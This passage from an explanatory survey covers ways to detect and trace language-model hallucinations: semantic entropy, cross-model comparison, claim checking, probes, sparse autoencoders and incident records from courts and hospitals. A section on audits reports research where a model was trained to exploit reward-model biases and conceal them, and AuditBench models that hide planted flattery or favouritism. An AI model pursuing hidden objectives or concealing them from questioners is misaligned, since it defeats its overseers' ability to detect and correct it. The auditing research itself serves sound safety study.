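Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of trivia, science, general and maths questions, using chat models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Its average AUC, here the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher score than a random right one, was 0.790. Entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.691. A method that showed the model several of its own answers and asked whether the main one was true scored 0.698. The tests counted every wrong answer, including consistent errors that semantic entropy isn't designed to catch, so 0.790 probably understates how well it detects wrong answers that vary when the model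 is asked again.

The grouping can also fail. A model asked when BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The software put these answers in separate groups because the year doesn't entail the day, and so it flagged a correct answer as possibly wrong.

Later comparisons show that the result depends heavily on the model and the questions. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports that, for the small model Llama-3.2-1B, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.77 on one set of questions, compared with 0.62 for the probability of the whole answer. On another set, where the model seems to have got nearly everything wrong, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.54, close to chance.

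The method also takes a lot of computation. Besides the ten extra answers, it needs between 9 and 45 comparisons, depending on the number of groups, and each comparison can take two entailment checks. Turning each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then grouping similar lists, takes less computation. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) describes a version that uses a single encoder to produce these lists for many languages. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) groups individual tokens by meaning, rather than whole answers. On one set of questions, this raised the detection score for Llama-2-7B from 0.731 with plain probabilities to 0.767.

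### Errors that the model repeats

The weakness with repeated errors is more serious if such errors are common. Alansari and Luqman point out that if a model is overconfident about a false fact, all its answers may agree on it, and the method doesn't compare them with the outside world. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh and Shokri (2026) conclude from their experiments that detection techniques measure consistency rather than correctness.

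Huang and colleagues tested this on errors that had a mean probability of at least 95%. They sampled ten more answers to each question with moderate randomness. In Mistral-7B, 68% of the new answers repeated the same false name, and only 7% were right. More randomness reduced the repetition to 44%, but mostly by producing new wrong answers, and the share of right answers rose to just 12%.

Huang and colleagues also report that semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.78 on models before post-training and only 0.51 afterwards. In the *Nature* study, it scored between 0.78 and 0.81 on models that had all been through post-training. The results probably differ because Huang and colleagues looked only at errors the model was already sure of, whereas Farquhar and colleagues included every kind. If so, semantic entropy can be a fairly good detector overall but nearly useless on the errors that a filter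 based on token probabilities has let through. A developer who runs such a filter first should expect semantic entropy to add less than its published score suggests.

### Fourteen methods re-evaluated

Kim and colleagues (October 2026) also used the two small models from their labelling experiment to test 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The team included Yarin Gal, who also worked on the *Nature* paper. The 14 methods do not include semantic entropy, but they do include SelfCheckGPT, which also samples several answers and looks for contradictions.

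The team scored the methods against both sets of labels from that experiment, the answer-only set and the one that included an invitation to say "I don't know". They gave the methods only the original question. The table gives the averages for seven detectors based on uncertainty. A higher score means a stronger warning.

| Type of error | Score, answer-only labels | Missed | Score, labels with "I don't know" | Missed |
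|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 0.54 | 34% | 0.42 | 50% |
| Semantic illusion | 0.43 | 36% | 0.42 | 36% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 0.61 | 23% | 0.57 | 31% |

On average, the detectors gave their strongest warnings for expressed uncertainty, which Kim and colleagues don't count as hallucination. Methods that look for doubt in the model's wording were the best at finding expressed uncertainty and the worst at finding confabulations. Methods that use the model's internal activity did best on confabulations. Miss rates varied widely across the seven detectors, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 points, so the averages are a poor guide to any one detector. The 50% figure is also based on few questions, because inviting the model to express doubt had left few errors in that category.

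Kim and colleagues count it as a failure when a detector gives a strong warning and the model has expressed uncertainty. That seems too harsh for the right-hand columns, because the model answered most of those questions with confident falsehoods under the answer-only instructions, and users would want a warning about those. The detectors may therefore be fairly good at finding errors that the model would have admitted to doubting if asked. Inviting the model to say "I don't know" in the prompt is an easier way to find the same errors and is worth trying first.

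Correcting the errors was harder than detecting them. The uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they caught, but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations, the best result for that type. Even when the model seemed to lack the fact, outside information usually failed to help.

### Asking several models

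Supporters of uncertainty methods accept that one model's consistency isn't proof of accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues state that semantic entropy doesn't address consistent errors learned from the training data, but argue that unstable errors are common enough to make catching them alone worthwhile. Six months before the re-evaluation, *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) proposed extending the approach by comparing a model's answers with those of other models.

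Their method measures how similar in meaning two answers are, on a scale where 1 means identical. Let $\bar s_{\text{self}}$ be the average similarity among the model's own answers and $\bar s_{\text{cross}}$ the average similarity between its answers and those of the comparison models. Then

$$\text{total uncertainty} = (1-\bar s_{\text{self}}) + (\bar s_{\text{self}} - \bar s_{\text{cross}}) = 1 - \bar s_{\text{cross}}$$

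The first bracket measures the model's disagreement with itself, and the second measures how much more it disagrees with the others. Suppose a model always names G12D, while three of four comparison models always name G12C and the fourth also names G12D. If different answers have a similarity of 0, the first bracket is 0 and the second is 0.75, so the error that semantic entropy missed gets a high score.

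Hamidieh and colleagues compared answers from five models of similar size, each from a different company. Two answers from each model took about as much computation as ten from one model, and gave better results across ten tasks. In the 5% of cases where a model's own answers were most consistent, it disagreed with the other models significantly more when it was wrong. Comparing models worked best on questions with a single right answer.

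Comparing a model's answer with other models' answers fails to catch an error when the models share a misconception, which is likely for falsehoods that are common on the web. It also raises a false alarm when the model being checked is right and the others are wrong. This would probably happen often when checking the strongest model available, because the comparison models would know less.

### Checking each claim against a source

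The most expensive method compares the answer with outside evidence, so it can catch an error that every model repeats. Like HalluHard's grader, the software splits the answer into claims, retrieves a source for each and has a model judge the match, but it does this on live answers. Each step can fail:

- **Splitting.** "Curie won the physics prize in 1903 and the chemistry prize in 1911" should become two claims. If the second becomes "She won the prize in 1911", a judge can't tell who won or which prize. Splitting can also drop a qualifier such as "possibly", or separate statements that are true individually but misleading together.
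- **Retrieval.** The search may find a different person with the same name, an outdated page or a page that repeats the error. It may also find nothing, which doesn't show that the claim is false. Obscure facts are the hardest to find sources for, and models are most often wrong about them.
- **Judging.** The judge may accept a passage that is on the right subject but doesn't support the claim, or ignore the passage and rely on its own knowledge.

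Xu and colleagues show why a judge needs the source. They trained a model with 14 billion weights to find many types of hallucination, and it correctly judged whether an output contained one for 89% of their test outputs. But it often passed plain factual errors as correct, mainly because it lacked the background knowledge. One such error is listing TF-IDF, a formula for weighting words, as a pretrained language model, which only someone who knows what TF-IDF is, or looks it up, would notice.

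Errors compound across the three steps. If splitting preserves 95% of false claims, retrieval finds the right evidence for 90% of those, and the judge is right about 88% of the claims that remain, the system catches $0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.88$, or 75%, of false claims for the right reason. False alarms also add up in long answers. If the system wrongly flags 5% of true claims, an accurate answer with 20 independent claims has a $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%, chance of at least one false alarm.

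A tester can check an answer claim by claim without retrieving sources. Farquhar and colleagues did this with biographies of 21 little-known people. They had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the researchers computed semantic entropy over those answers and the original claim. If the three new answers agree with each other but not with the claim, the four answers form groups of three and one, and the entropy is 0.56.

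*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a version that sorts 25 new responses by whether they support the original claim, contradict it or do neither, then computes the entropy of these three groups. Because this calculation leaves out the original claim, the entropy is zero whether all 25 responses support the claim or all 25 contradict it. A tester who uses this version should also check which group the responses fall into.

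### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 40 of them, or 4%, are wrong. A detector that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of right answers will produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Right answers | 96 | 864 | 960 |
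| Total | 128 | 872 | 1,000 |

Only 32 of the 128 alarms, or 25%, are correct. In general, if $b$ is the error rate, $s$ the share of errors caught and $f$ the share of right answers flagged, the share of correct alarms is

$$\frac{bs}{bs + (1-b)f}$$

If the model got 40% of answers wrong, 84% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. AUC doesn't depend on the model's error rate, so readers can't tell from a published AUC what share of alarms will be false in practice. Researchers also tend to test detectors where errors are common. For example, Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages that accompany some of their questions because the models would otherwise have made too few mistakes to study.

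The detector in the example is still useful. By checking the 13% of answers it flags, a reviewer would find 80% of the errors, and only 0.9% of the remaining answers would be wrong. But reviewers who see three false alarms for every real error may start to dismiss all the alarms.

### Choosing the cut-off by the cost of an error

Every score needs a cut-off above which the software raises an alarm. A lower cut-off catches more errors but also flags more right answers. The best choice depends on how bad an undetected error is compared with the effort of a check. If a check always corrects a wrong answer, and an undetected error is $E$ times as bad as the effort of a check, an answer is worth checking when its probability of being wrong is greater than $1/E$.

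In the example, 25% of the flagged answers are wrong, so checking them is worthwhile only if an error costs more than 4 times as much as a check. If an error costs more than 109 times as much, the unflagged answers are worth checking too, and the detector no longer saves work. The table shows the total cost for the same 1,000 answers at three cut-offs of an imaginary detector.

| Policy | Errors caught | Right answers flagged | $E=5$ | $E=10$ | $E=100$ | $E=1{,}000$ |
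|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 0% | 200 | 400 | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| High cut-off | 50% | 2% | **139** | 239 | 2,039 | 20,039 |
| Middle cut-off | 80% | 10% | 168 | **208** | 928 | 8,128 |
| Low cut-off | 95% | 40% | 432 | 442 | **622** | 2,422 |
| Check everything | 100% | 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | **1,000** |

The high cut-off might suit a trivia app, but a tool that suggests drug doses may need a person to check every answer. The table's figures are also optimistic, because a detector with these three cut-offs would have an AUC of about 0.90, well above the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues report for semantic entropy, and because real reviewers miss some errors.

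A developer should measure the detector on answers from the intended use, because both $s$ and $f$ can change with the model and the subject. Even a sample of 1,000 answers contains only 40 errors if the error rate is 4%, so a measured catch rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 12 points. The developer should repeat the measurement after every model update, since post-training can shift the scores.

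Someone also has to check a random sample of the unflagged answers against sources, because repeated errors end up among them. If 0.9% of the unflagged answers are wrong, a reviewer needs to check about 325 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

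## Looking inside the model for missing knowledge and hidden training faults

A confident error that a model repeats every time looks the same from the outside as a right answer. The two may still differ inside the model, because Kim and colleagues found that detectors using internal activity did best on confabulations. Checking this requires access to the model's weights, which mainly developers, users of open models and invited auditors have.

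### Training a linear probe

A model's weights stay fixed while people use it, but every input produces different internal activity. For each token, each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, has 28 layers and 2,048 numbers in each state. A linear probe is a small classifier that reads one property from such a list $h$:

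$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $w$ contains one weight for each number in the state, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. To train a probe for invented names, a developer collects hidden states from text in which someone has checked the names, and labels each one $y=1$ for an invented name or $y=0$ for a real one. Training leaves the language model unchanged. Each example adds $\eta(y-p)h$ to $w$ and $\eta(y-p)$ to $b$, where $\eta$ is the step size.

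Suppose each state has only two numbers, with (2, 1) for an invented name and (0, 2) for a real one. The probe starts with all its weights at zero, so it gives both names a probability of 50%. With $\eta=1$, the invented name adds (1, 0.5) to $w$ and the real one subtracts (0, 1), which makes $w$ equal to (1, −0.5). The changes to $b$ cancel out. The total is now 1.5 for the invented name and −1 for the real one, so their probabilities are 82% and 27%. More steps would move them further apart.

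A successful probe shows that the model's activity contains the information, but not that the model uses it. Researchers test that by changing the activity and seeing whether the answer changes, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers on X-rays.

### Familiar names and the default to decline

Researchers can also look for patterns without deciding in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few patterns in a large dictionary:

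$$h \approx \sum_f a_f\, d_f$$

Each pattern $d_f$ is called a feature, and $a_f$ is how active it is. Researchers work out what a feature responds to by reading the text that activates it. They can "steer" the model by adding a multiple of the feature to the hidden state $h$, giving $h + \alpha d_f$.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) used a related tool on Claude 3.5 Haiku to study why the model answers some questions and declines others. The model declines by default, because some features that push towards "I can't answer" are active whenever someone asks the assistant a question. A familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan's, activates "known entity" features, which suppress this default so the model answers. An unfamiliar name, such as "Michael Batkin", leaves the default in place.

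On this account, a model can give a false answer when the name is familiar but the fact is missing. Anthropic's researchers found such a case when they asked a model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several of the "known" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It had already declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

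The researchers also produced the error deliberately. When they activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model fairly consistently replied that he plays chess. But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and takes a few hours of work even for a short prompt. The account is therefore well supported for a few examples, but it doesn't show what share of Claude's errors arise this way.

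Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found similar features in Google's open Gemma 2 models. They asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then scored each feature by

$$s = f_{\text{unknown}} - f_{\text{known}}$$

where the two terms are the shares of unknown and known names that activate it. A feature active on 80% of unknown names and 10% of known ones would score 0.7. To find a general signal, they chose the feature whose lowest score across the four subjects was highest. It responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a film called "20 Angry Men", but not to the real names.

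Strengthening this feature made the 2-billion-weight Gemma decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and removing it from the weights made the model decline far fewer. Strengthening the opposite, "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. Ferrando and colleagues saw similar but weaker effects in a larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

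Not every model declines by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 questions, including 153 about obscure facts that were probably in its training data. The model got 102 of the obscure questions wrong and declined none of them. All 147 of its refusals were to questions about events after its training data ended, and most of those questions named a recent year. This model seems to attempt an answer by default, and a recent date can make it decline instead. Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Claude, declining 475 of the 487 questions about recent events that it didn't answer correctly.

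Kazei then steered Qwen towards declining on 30 questions it had answered wrongly. Under strong steering, 97% of the replies began with words typical of a refusal, such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", but only 30% ended up as refusals. The rest still gave an answer. Forcing the model to start with those words worked about as well. Steering the other way on questions it had declined mostly produced wrong answers, so the model had little hidden knowledge on those questions.

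A tester can check for the weakness Anthropic describes without looking inside the model, by asking about unknown people and asking for obscure facts about famous ones. A model has the weakness if it declines to answer about the unknown people but invents facts about the famous ones.

### Flagging invented details as the model writes

The methods that sample several answers or search for sources need time after the model has finished writing, but a probe can read each token's hidden state as the model produces it. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates, citations and similar details as the model writes them.

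The researchers asked five open models for long, detailed answers on subjects including science, famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the details in each answer, searched the web for them and labelled them as supported or not. With some trivia answers added, this gave about 25,000 labelled answers. The probe reads a layer near the end of the network and gives each detail the score of its highest-scoring token, which matters for a phrase like "born in 2002", where only the last digits may be wrong.

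The table gives the AUC for Llama-3.3-70B. The probe scores each detail in the first two tests and the answer in the other two. The last column is for probes trained together with a small set of extra weights inside the language model.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with extra weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
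| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Maths problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The medical questions came from a collection the probes had not seen in training. The maths problems had no names or dates to flag, so the result on them suggests that the probes had picked up a broader sign of error. The probes were less impressive on short answers from the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, where the linear probe scored 0.92 and the uncertainty of the token probabilities alone scored 0.94.

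Probes also worked on text from other models, usually with an AUC within 0.02 to 0.04 of that on their own model's text. A company could therefore check a commercial model's output with a probe on an open model, though running the second model takes extra computation. Training probes on short answers saves labelling work but is a poor substitute for training on long ones, because it lowered the AUC on long answers by about 0.10.

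The extra weights can change what the model writes. To limit this, Obeso and colleagues penalised changes to the model's token probabilities during training. For Llama-3.1-8B, a version that barely changed those probabilities still had an AUC of 0.89. A linear probe avoids the problem because it only reads the model's activity.

Even the best probes make too many mistakes to be used alone. With the cut-off set to wrongly flag 10% of supported details, the best one caught 72% of the invented details in the 70B model's long answers. If 5% of the details in a text were invented, only about 28% of its alarms would be correct. The team also tried stopping the model and replying "I don't know" whenever a score passed a threshold. They had to give up about half of the correct answers to reduce hallucinations meaningfully.

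Some errors contain no invented detail. For example, a sentence can name a real judge and a real case but be false because that judge never heard that case. The labelling software sometimes marked a longer phrase when it found an error of this kind, but Obeso and colleagues did not design the probes to detect such errors.

The labels are another weak point. When the team planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, the labelling software caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. It also counted a detail as invented when the search found too little information to decide. True but obscure details may therefore be labelled as invented in both the training and the test data, so a probe that learned to flag obscure details would be scored as correct for doing so. A tester could check for this by having a person verify a sample of obscure details and scoring the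 probe on those alone.

### Probes that read the question instead

A probe can also learn a shortcut. If a model usually fails on questions that mention a recent year, a probe can predict its errors by detecting the year, without using any information about what the model knows. Kazei therefore compared each probe with simple classifiers that were given only the question and facts about it, such as its subject.

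Classifiers using the question's text matched much of the probe's apparent success. The probe was 98.2% accurate at telling whether a question concerned events after Qwen's training data ended, but a text classifier reached about 95%. At predicting whether Qwen's answer would be right, the probe beat the best text classifier by at most 3 points, which was within the variation between test splits. Its lead was larger, at 7.4 points, when predicting whether Qwen would decline or give a wrong answer.

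Kazei then tested correctness probes on PopQA, a public set of factual questions, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

| Model | Probe's lead over the best question-only classifier |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.8 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 points |

The difference between the two Qwen models is small, so size doesn't explain Llama's lead. Kazei suggests post-training as the reason. Llama 3's developers identified questions that the model answered confidently but wrongly and trained it to decline them, while the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma 2 describe no such stage. This explanation is plausible, but the three model families differ in many other ways.

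The same pattern appeared when Kazei trained a probe on one set of questions and used it on another without retraining. Llama's probe kept about 81% of its advantage over always giving the most common label, while Qwen's and Gemma's probes lost most of theirs. Alansari and Luqman similarly warn that detectors that compare numerical representations of meaning can get worse on unfamiliar subjects.

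These failures don't contradict the transfer to medical text and maths. Kazei's probes read the model's state before it had written anything, whereas Obeso and colleagues' probes read the answer as it appeared and learned from much more varied text. Kazei's models were also small, with at most 4 billion weights. Anyone who buys a probe-based detector should test it on questions from a source not used in its training. They should also ask how well a classifier does when given only the question, because if it does nearly as well as the probe, access to the model's internals is adding little.

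### Faults nobody has thought to test for

A probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already suspect the fault. Shortcuts, poisoned data and traits passed on by subliminal learning may all produce behaviour that no one has thought to label. Looking for such behaviour requires an open-ended investigation, usually called an audit. It is hard to judge how good an auditor is unless someone else already knows what there is to find.

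Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere set up such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They planted a fault involving reward models, which score a language model's answers during post-training and can be biased. They first trained a language model on invented documents about a study of these biases. The documents described many biases, including a preference for recipes with chocolate and for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of the biases and not to reveal them when asked.

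The model also began to exploit biases that this later training had left out. It had apparently learned a general aim of pleasing reward models rather than a list of habits. An ordinary test would probably not reveal this, because chocolate in one recipe looks like an isolated odd suggestion.

Four teams then had up to three days to find out what was wrong, without knowing how the model had been trained. Three teams could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose the objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

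This is good evidence that access helps, but four teams are too few to show which kind of access mattered most. The training data contained documents describing the biases, so a team that found those documents had a large part of the answer. Searching the data this way wouldn't help with subliminal learning, where the data may be only lists of numbers.

Anthropic's researchers later examined the model's internal activity, this time knowing what they were looking for. One feature represented the biases described in the invented study. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one when they presented the same text without the conversation format. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability of an extra verse after one poem from about 48% to 12%. It also changed the model's answer about the best ingredient for soup from chocolate to vegetables.

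Human audits are slow, so developers have begun to automate them. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that an AI agent working alone found this model's hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised the rate to 42%.

A test on one model is also narrow. *AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, provides 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring a country. The models don't reveal the behaviour when asked directly. The researchers gave an AI agent different sets of tools and counted how often it identified the behaviour. Tools for looking inside the model sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that sent the model many varied prompts. Some tools produced useful evidence on their own but didn't help the agent, which often failed to use them well.

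These results seem to conflict with the first experiment, in which only the team limited to prompts failed. But they compare tools used by an AI agent, while the first experiment compared human teams, three of which also had the training data. An auditor with full access should try both approaches.

### Whether planted faults are too easy to find

The faults planted in these experiments may be easier to find than natural ones, and there is some evidence for this. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Julian Minder and colleagues compared models' activity before and after fine-tuning on a single subject. The difference revealed the subject even when the models were reading unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data largely removed this trace. Natural faults usually develop during training on a broad mixture of data, so they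 may leave no such trace.

*AuditBench* also found that planted behaviours were easier to find when the model had learned them from documents describing them than when it had learned them from example conversations. Marks and colleagues began with such documents, so their model may have been one of the easier cases.

They argue that auditors need planted faults to practise on and to measure progress. When an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing, nobody can tell whether the auditors missed a fault or there was none. *AuditBench* partly answers the objection by using several training methods and by training its models not to disclose their faults. That extra training may make some planted faults harder to find than natural ones. The asthma rule in the pneumonia system, for example, was a natural fault that was easy to see once doctors had a model they could read.

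An auditing method must therefore be able to find planted faults, but its success rate may not carry over to natural ones. Anthropic's researchers accept that if a search with their current tools finds nothing, the estimated risk should fall only slightly. A developer who reports a clean audit should also report how many planted faults the same auditors found with the same access and time. If they found only 5 out of 14, the clean audit is very weak evidence that the model has no hidden faults.

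## Tracing errors found in use to their cause

A fault that tests and audits miss stays hidden until somebody runs into it, perhaps a user, an opponent in court or a doctor who knows the patient. Whether the developer can then find the cause depends a lot on what that person saved.

### Invented citations in court

Courts have produced an unusually full public record of such errors, because opposing lawyers have good reason to look for them and judges explain their decisions in writing. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, collects decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on content invented by AI. Most involve citations of cases that don't exist, but the database also records false quotations and real cases cited for arguments they don't support. It includes some decisions in which AI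 use was alleged but not confirmed, and leaves out fake citations that no court has discussed.

The database listed 1,522 cases in late May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Of the 2,184, 1,492 came from the United States. By Vaquill's count, 885 of the US cases involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The number of entries for US lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026. Only 116 of the 587 record a professional sanction, and many of the others are warnings or orders to explain the error.

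The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes one of the harshest penalties, in the New York trademark case *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*. The defendant's lawyer filed a brief citing 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. He had put it through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. When the judge ordered him to explain, his response and a later brief each contained another false citation. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment because of the filings, so his client lost the case. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

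Even people looking for invented cases can miss some. In an Oregon dispute over a winery, the defendants' lawyers pointed out two nonexistent cases in one brief. According to Mondaq's *Use Of AI-hallucinated Cases Results In $100K In Penalties*, they did not yet know that a brief filed the same day cited seven more. In Louisiana, a law clerk caught invented quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge then found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

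These records are of little use for finding causes. A developer can't reproduce an error from them, because 466 of the 587 entries for US lawyers list the tool only as "implied" or "unidentified", and the database has no field for the prompt or the model version. The OECD's incident monitor, which uses news reports, classifies events by whether they have caused harm, not by what caused them. OECD's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Practice Lead to Court Sanctions and Fines* (2025) counts invented citations as an "incident" because they had already misled courts, whereas a "hazard" could cause harm later.

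### Why a count is not an error rate

The number of cases in the database depends on much more than how often chatbots invent citations. Roughly, it is

$$C = N \times h \times u \times d$$

where $N$ is the number of briefs that lawyers draft with AI, $h$ the share of drafts with an invented citation, $u$ the share of those that the lawyer fails to correct, and $d$ the share of the resulting bad briefs that lead to a recorded decision.

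Suppose lawyers draft 100,000 briefs with AI in one year, $h$ and $u$ are both 10%, and $d$ is 20%. The database gains 200 cases. The next year, lawyers draft 400,000 briefs, better tools cut $h$ to 5%, and judges who now know what to look for raise $d$ to 40%. The database gains 800 cases, four times as many as the year before, even though the tools' error rate has halved.

Nobody knows $N$ for real courts, or how many false citations went unchallenged. The database is good evidence that the problem is widespread and that lawyers keep failing to check. It can't show whether the models are getting better or worse, or which one is safest. ChatGPT appears more often than any other tool in the US entries for lawyers, but lawyers may also use it the most.

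### Summaries of hospital records

A hospital can calculate an error rate because it knows how many summaries its software wrote. In a preprint from August 2026, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated Epic IP Insights, an assistant that summarises patients' electronic records, in a seven-hospital system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports the main results.

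The researchers collected 706 summaries from 445 hospital encounters. They built an automated detector that split each summary into small units of content and flagged hallucinated ones. They developed it on 30 summaries and tested it on another five, where the detector and physicians agreed on 96.95% of 295 units. On the remaining 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units as hallucinated.

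The headline "twelve percent of time" is misleading because the figure is the share of units the detector flagged, not the share of summaries or patients. An average summary had about 60 units, so the detector flagged about seven in each. The detector also makes mistakes, and it disagreed with the physicians on about 3% of units. If all of those were false alarms, the true rate would be nearer 9%, and if all were missed errors, it would be nearer 15%. This range assumes that five summaries are representative of the rest.

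The assistant used an average of 5.8% of the available notes. Hospital notes often repeat one another, so a good summary could skip many of them without losing any facts. But if a diagnosis appears only in a skipped note, the summary will omit it, and the hallucination rate does not include omissions.

A pilot at Stanford found much lower error rates. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that physicians reviewed 100 summaries from another tool, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found hallucinations in 2% of them, inaccuracies in 20% and omissions in 25%. These are shares of whole summaries, so the gap between the two studies is even wider than it looks. The Stanford tool may well be better, but the studies also used different reviewers and probably different definitions. A physician reading a fluent summary can overlook errors that a program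 checking every unit would flag.

### Automation bias

People tend to accept a computer's suggestion even when they have the knowledge or evidence to reject it, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this by asking 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms, each with a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

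Something similar seems to happen with text. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-generated and physician-written summaries for 100 admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York. Residents, who are doctors in training, edited less of the AI drafts. Yet the senior physicians who reviewed the summaries found more errors in those drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. The residents may have trusted the polished writing too much, although it may also have needed less tidying.

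This matters for developers who use edits to monitor quality. Abridge, which makes software that writes notes from doctors' conversations with patients, says in HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026) that it tracks clinicians' edits, star ratings and comments after release. Judged by edits, the AI drafts at NYU would have looked better than the physicians' own. A fall in edits can mean that the notes have improved or that readers have stopped checking. To find out which, a hospital can have a second clinician compare a random sample of notes with the recordings or records, rather than rely on the person who already approved them.

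Reviewers' own accounts also suggest gaps in their checking. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* surveyed healthcare professionals, including 56 regular users of generative AI. These users said they checked an average of 70% of outputs line by line before adding them to the record, and those who trusted the tools more checked less. Nearly two-thirds had come across at least one error that mattered clinically.

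### From a report to a cause

A screenshot of a wrong answer is rarely enough to trace it. In the preprint on hospital records, the researchers generated 385 summaries a second time, and only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning. A doctor who reports an error and then asks for a new summary may find that the evidence has gone. The procedure therefore starts with saving the original:

1. **Save the case.** Keep the exact input, the output, the time, the model version, the standing instructions, earlier messages and any documents the software retrieved.
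2. **Reproduce it.** Run the same input many times and record how often the error occurs.
3. **Vary one component at a time.** Change the wording, a document, the model version or the server, and hold everything else fixed.
4. **Assign the fault.** Use whichever change removes the error to decide where to look, then confirm the cause on new inputs.
5. **Correct it, and keep the case as a permanent test** that every later version has to pass.

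| Change that removes the error | Likely source | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| A different server, chip or software version | serving | compare token probabilities for identical text |
| Respelling a name, or asking for the fact in the other direction | construction | try other names and facts of the same kind |
| Removing one detail from the input | learned cue | add the detail to inputs that were correct before |
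| Stating a penalty for wrong answers, or using the model from before a training stage | training | compare how the rewards scored right answers, wrong answers and abstentions |
| Retraining a small copy with suspect records corrected | data | look for the false claim or wrong label elsewhere in the training set |

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant reports that a patient is allergic to penicillin, and she isn't. The developer runs the assistant on the saved record 20 times and gets the error 12 times. The error occurs about as often on other servers and with the previous model version. The record contains the line "mother allergic to penicillin". When the developer deletes that line, all 20 summaries are correct. When the line says "mother allergic to latex", the assistant often reports that the patient is allergic to latex. The model has apparently learned to treat any allergy in a record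 as the patient's own, a shortcut that works for most records.

The permanent test should include other records that mention relatives' allergies. It should also include records of patients who have allergies themselves, since a fix that drops every allergy would otherwise pass.

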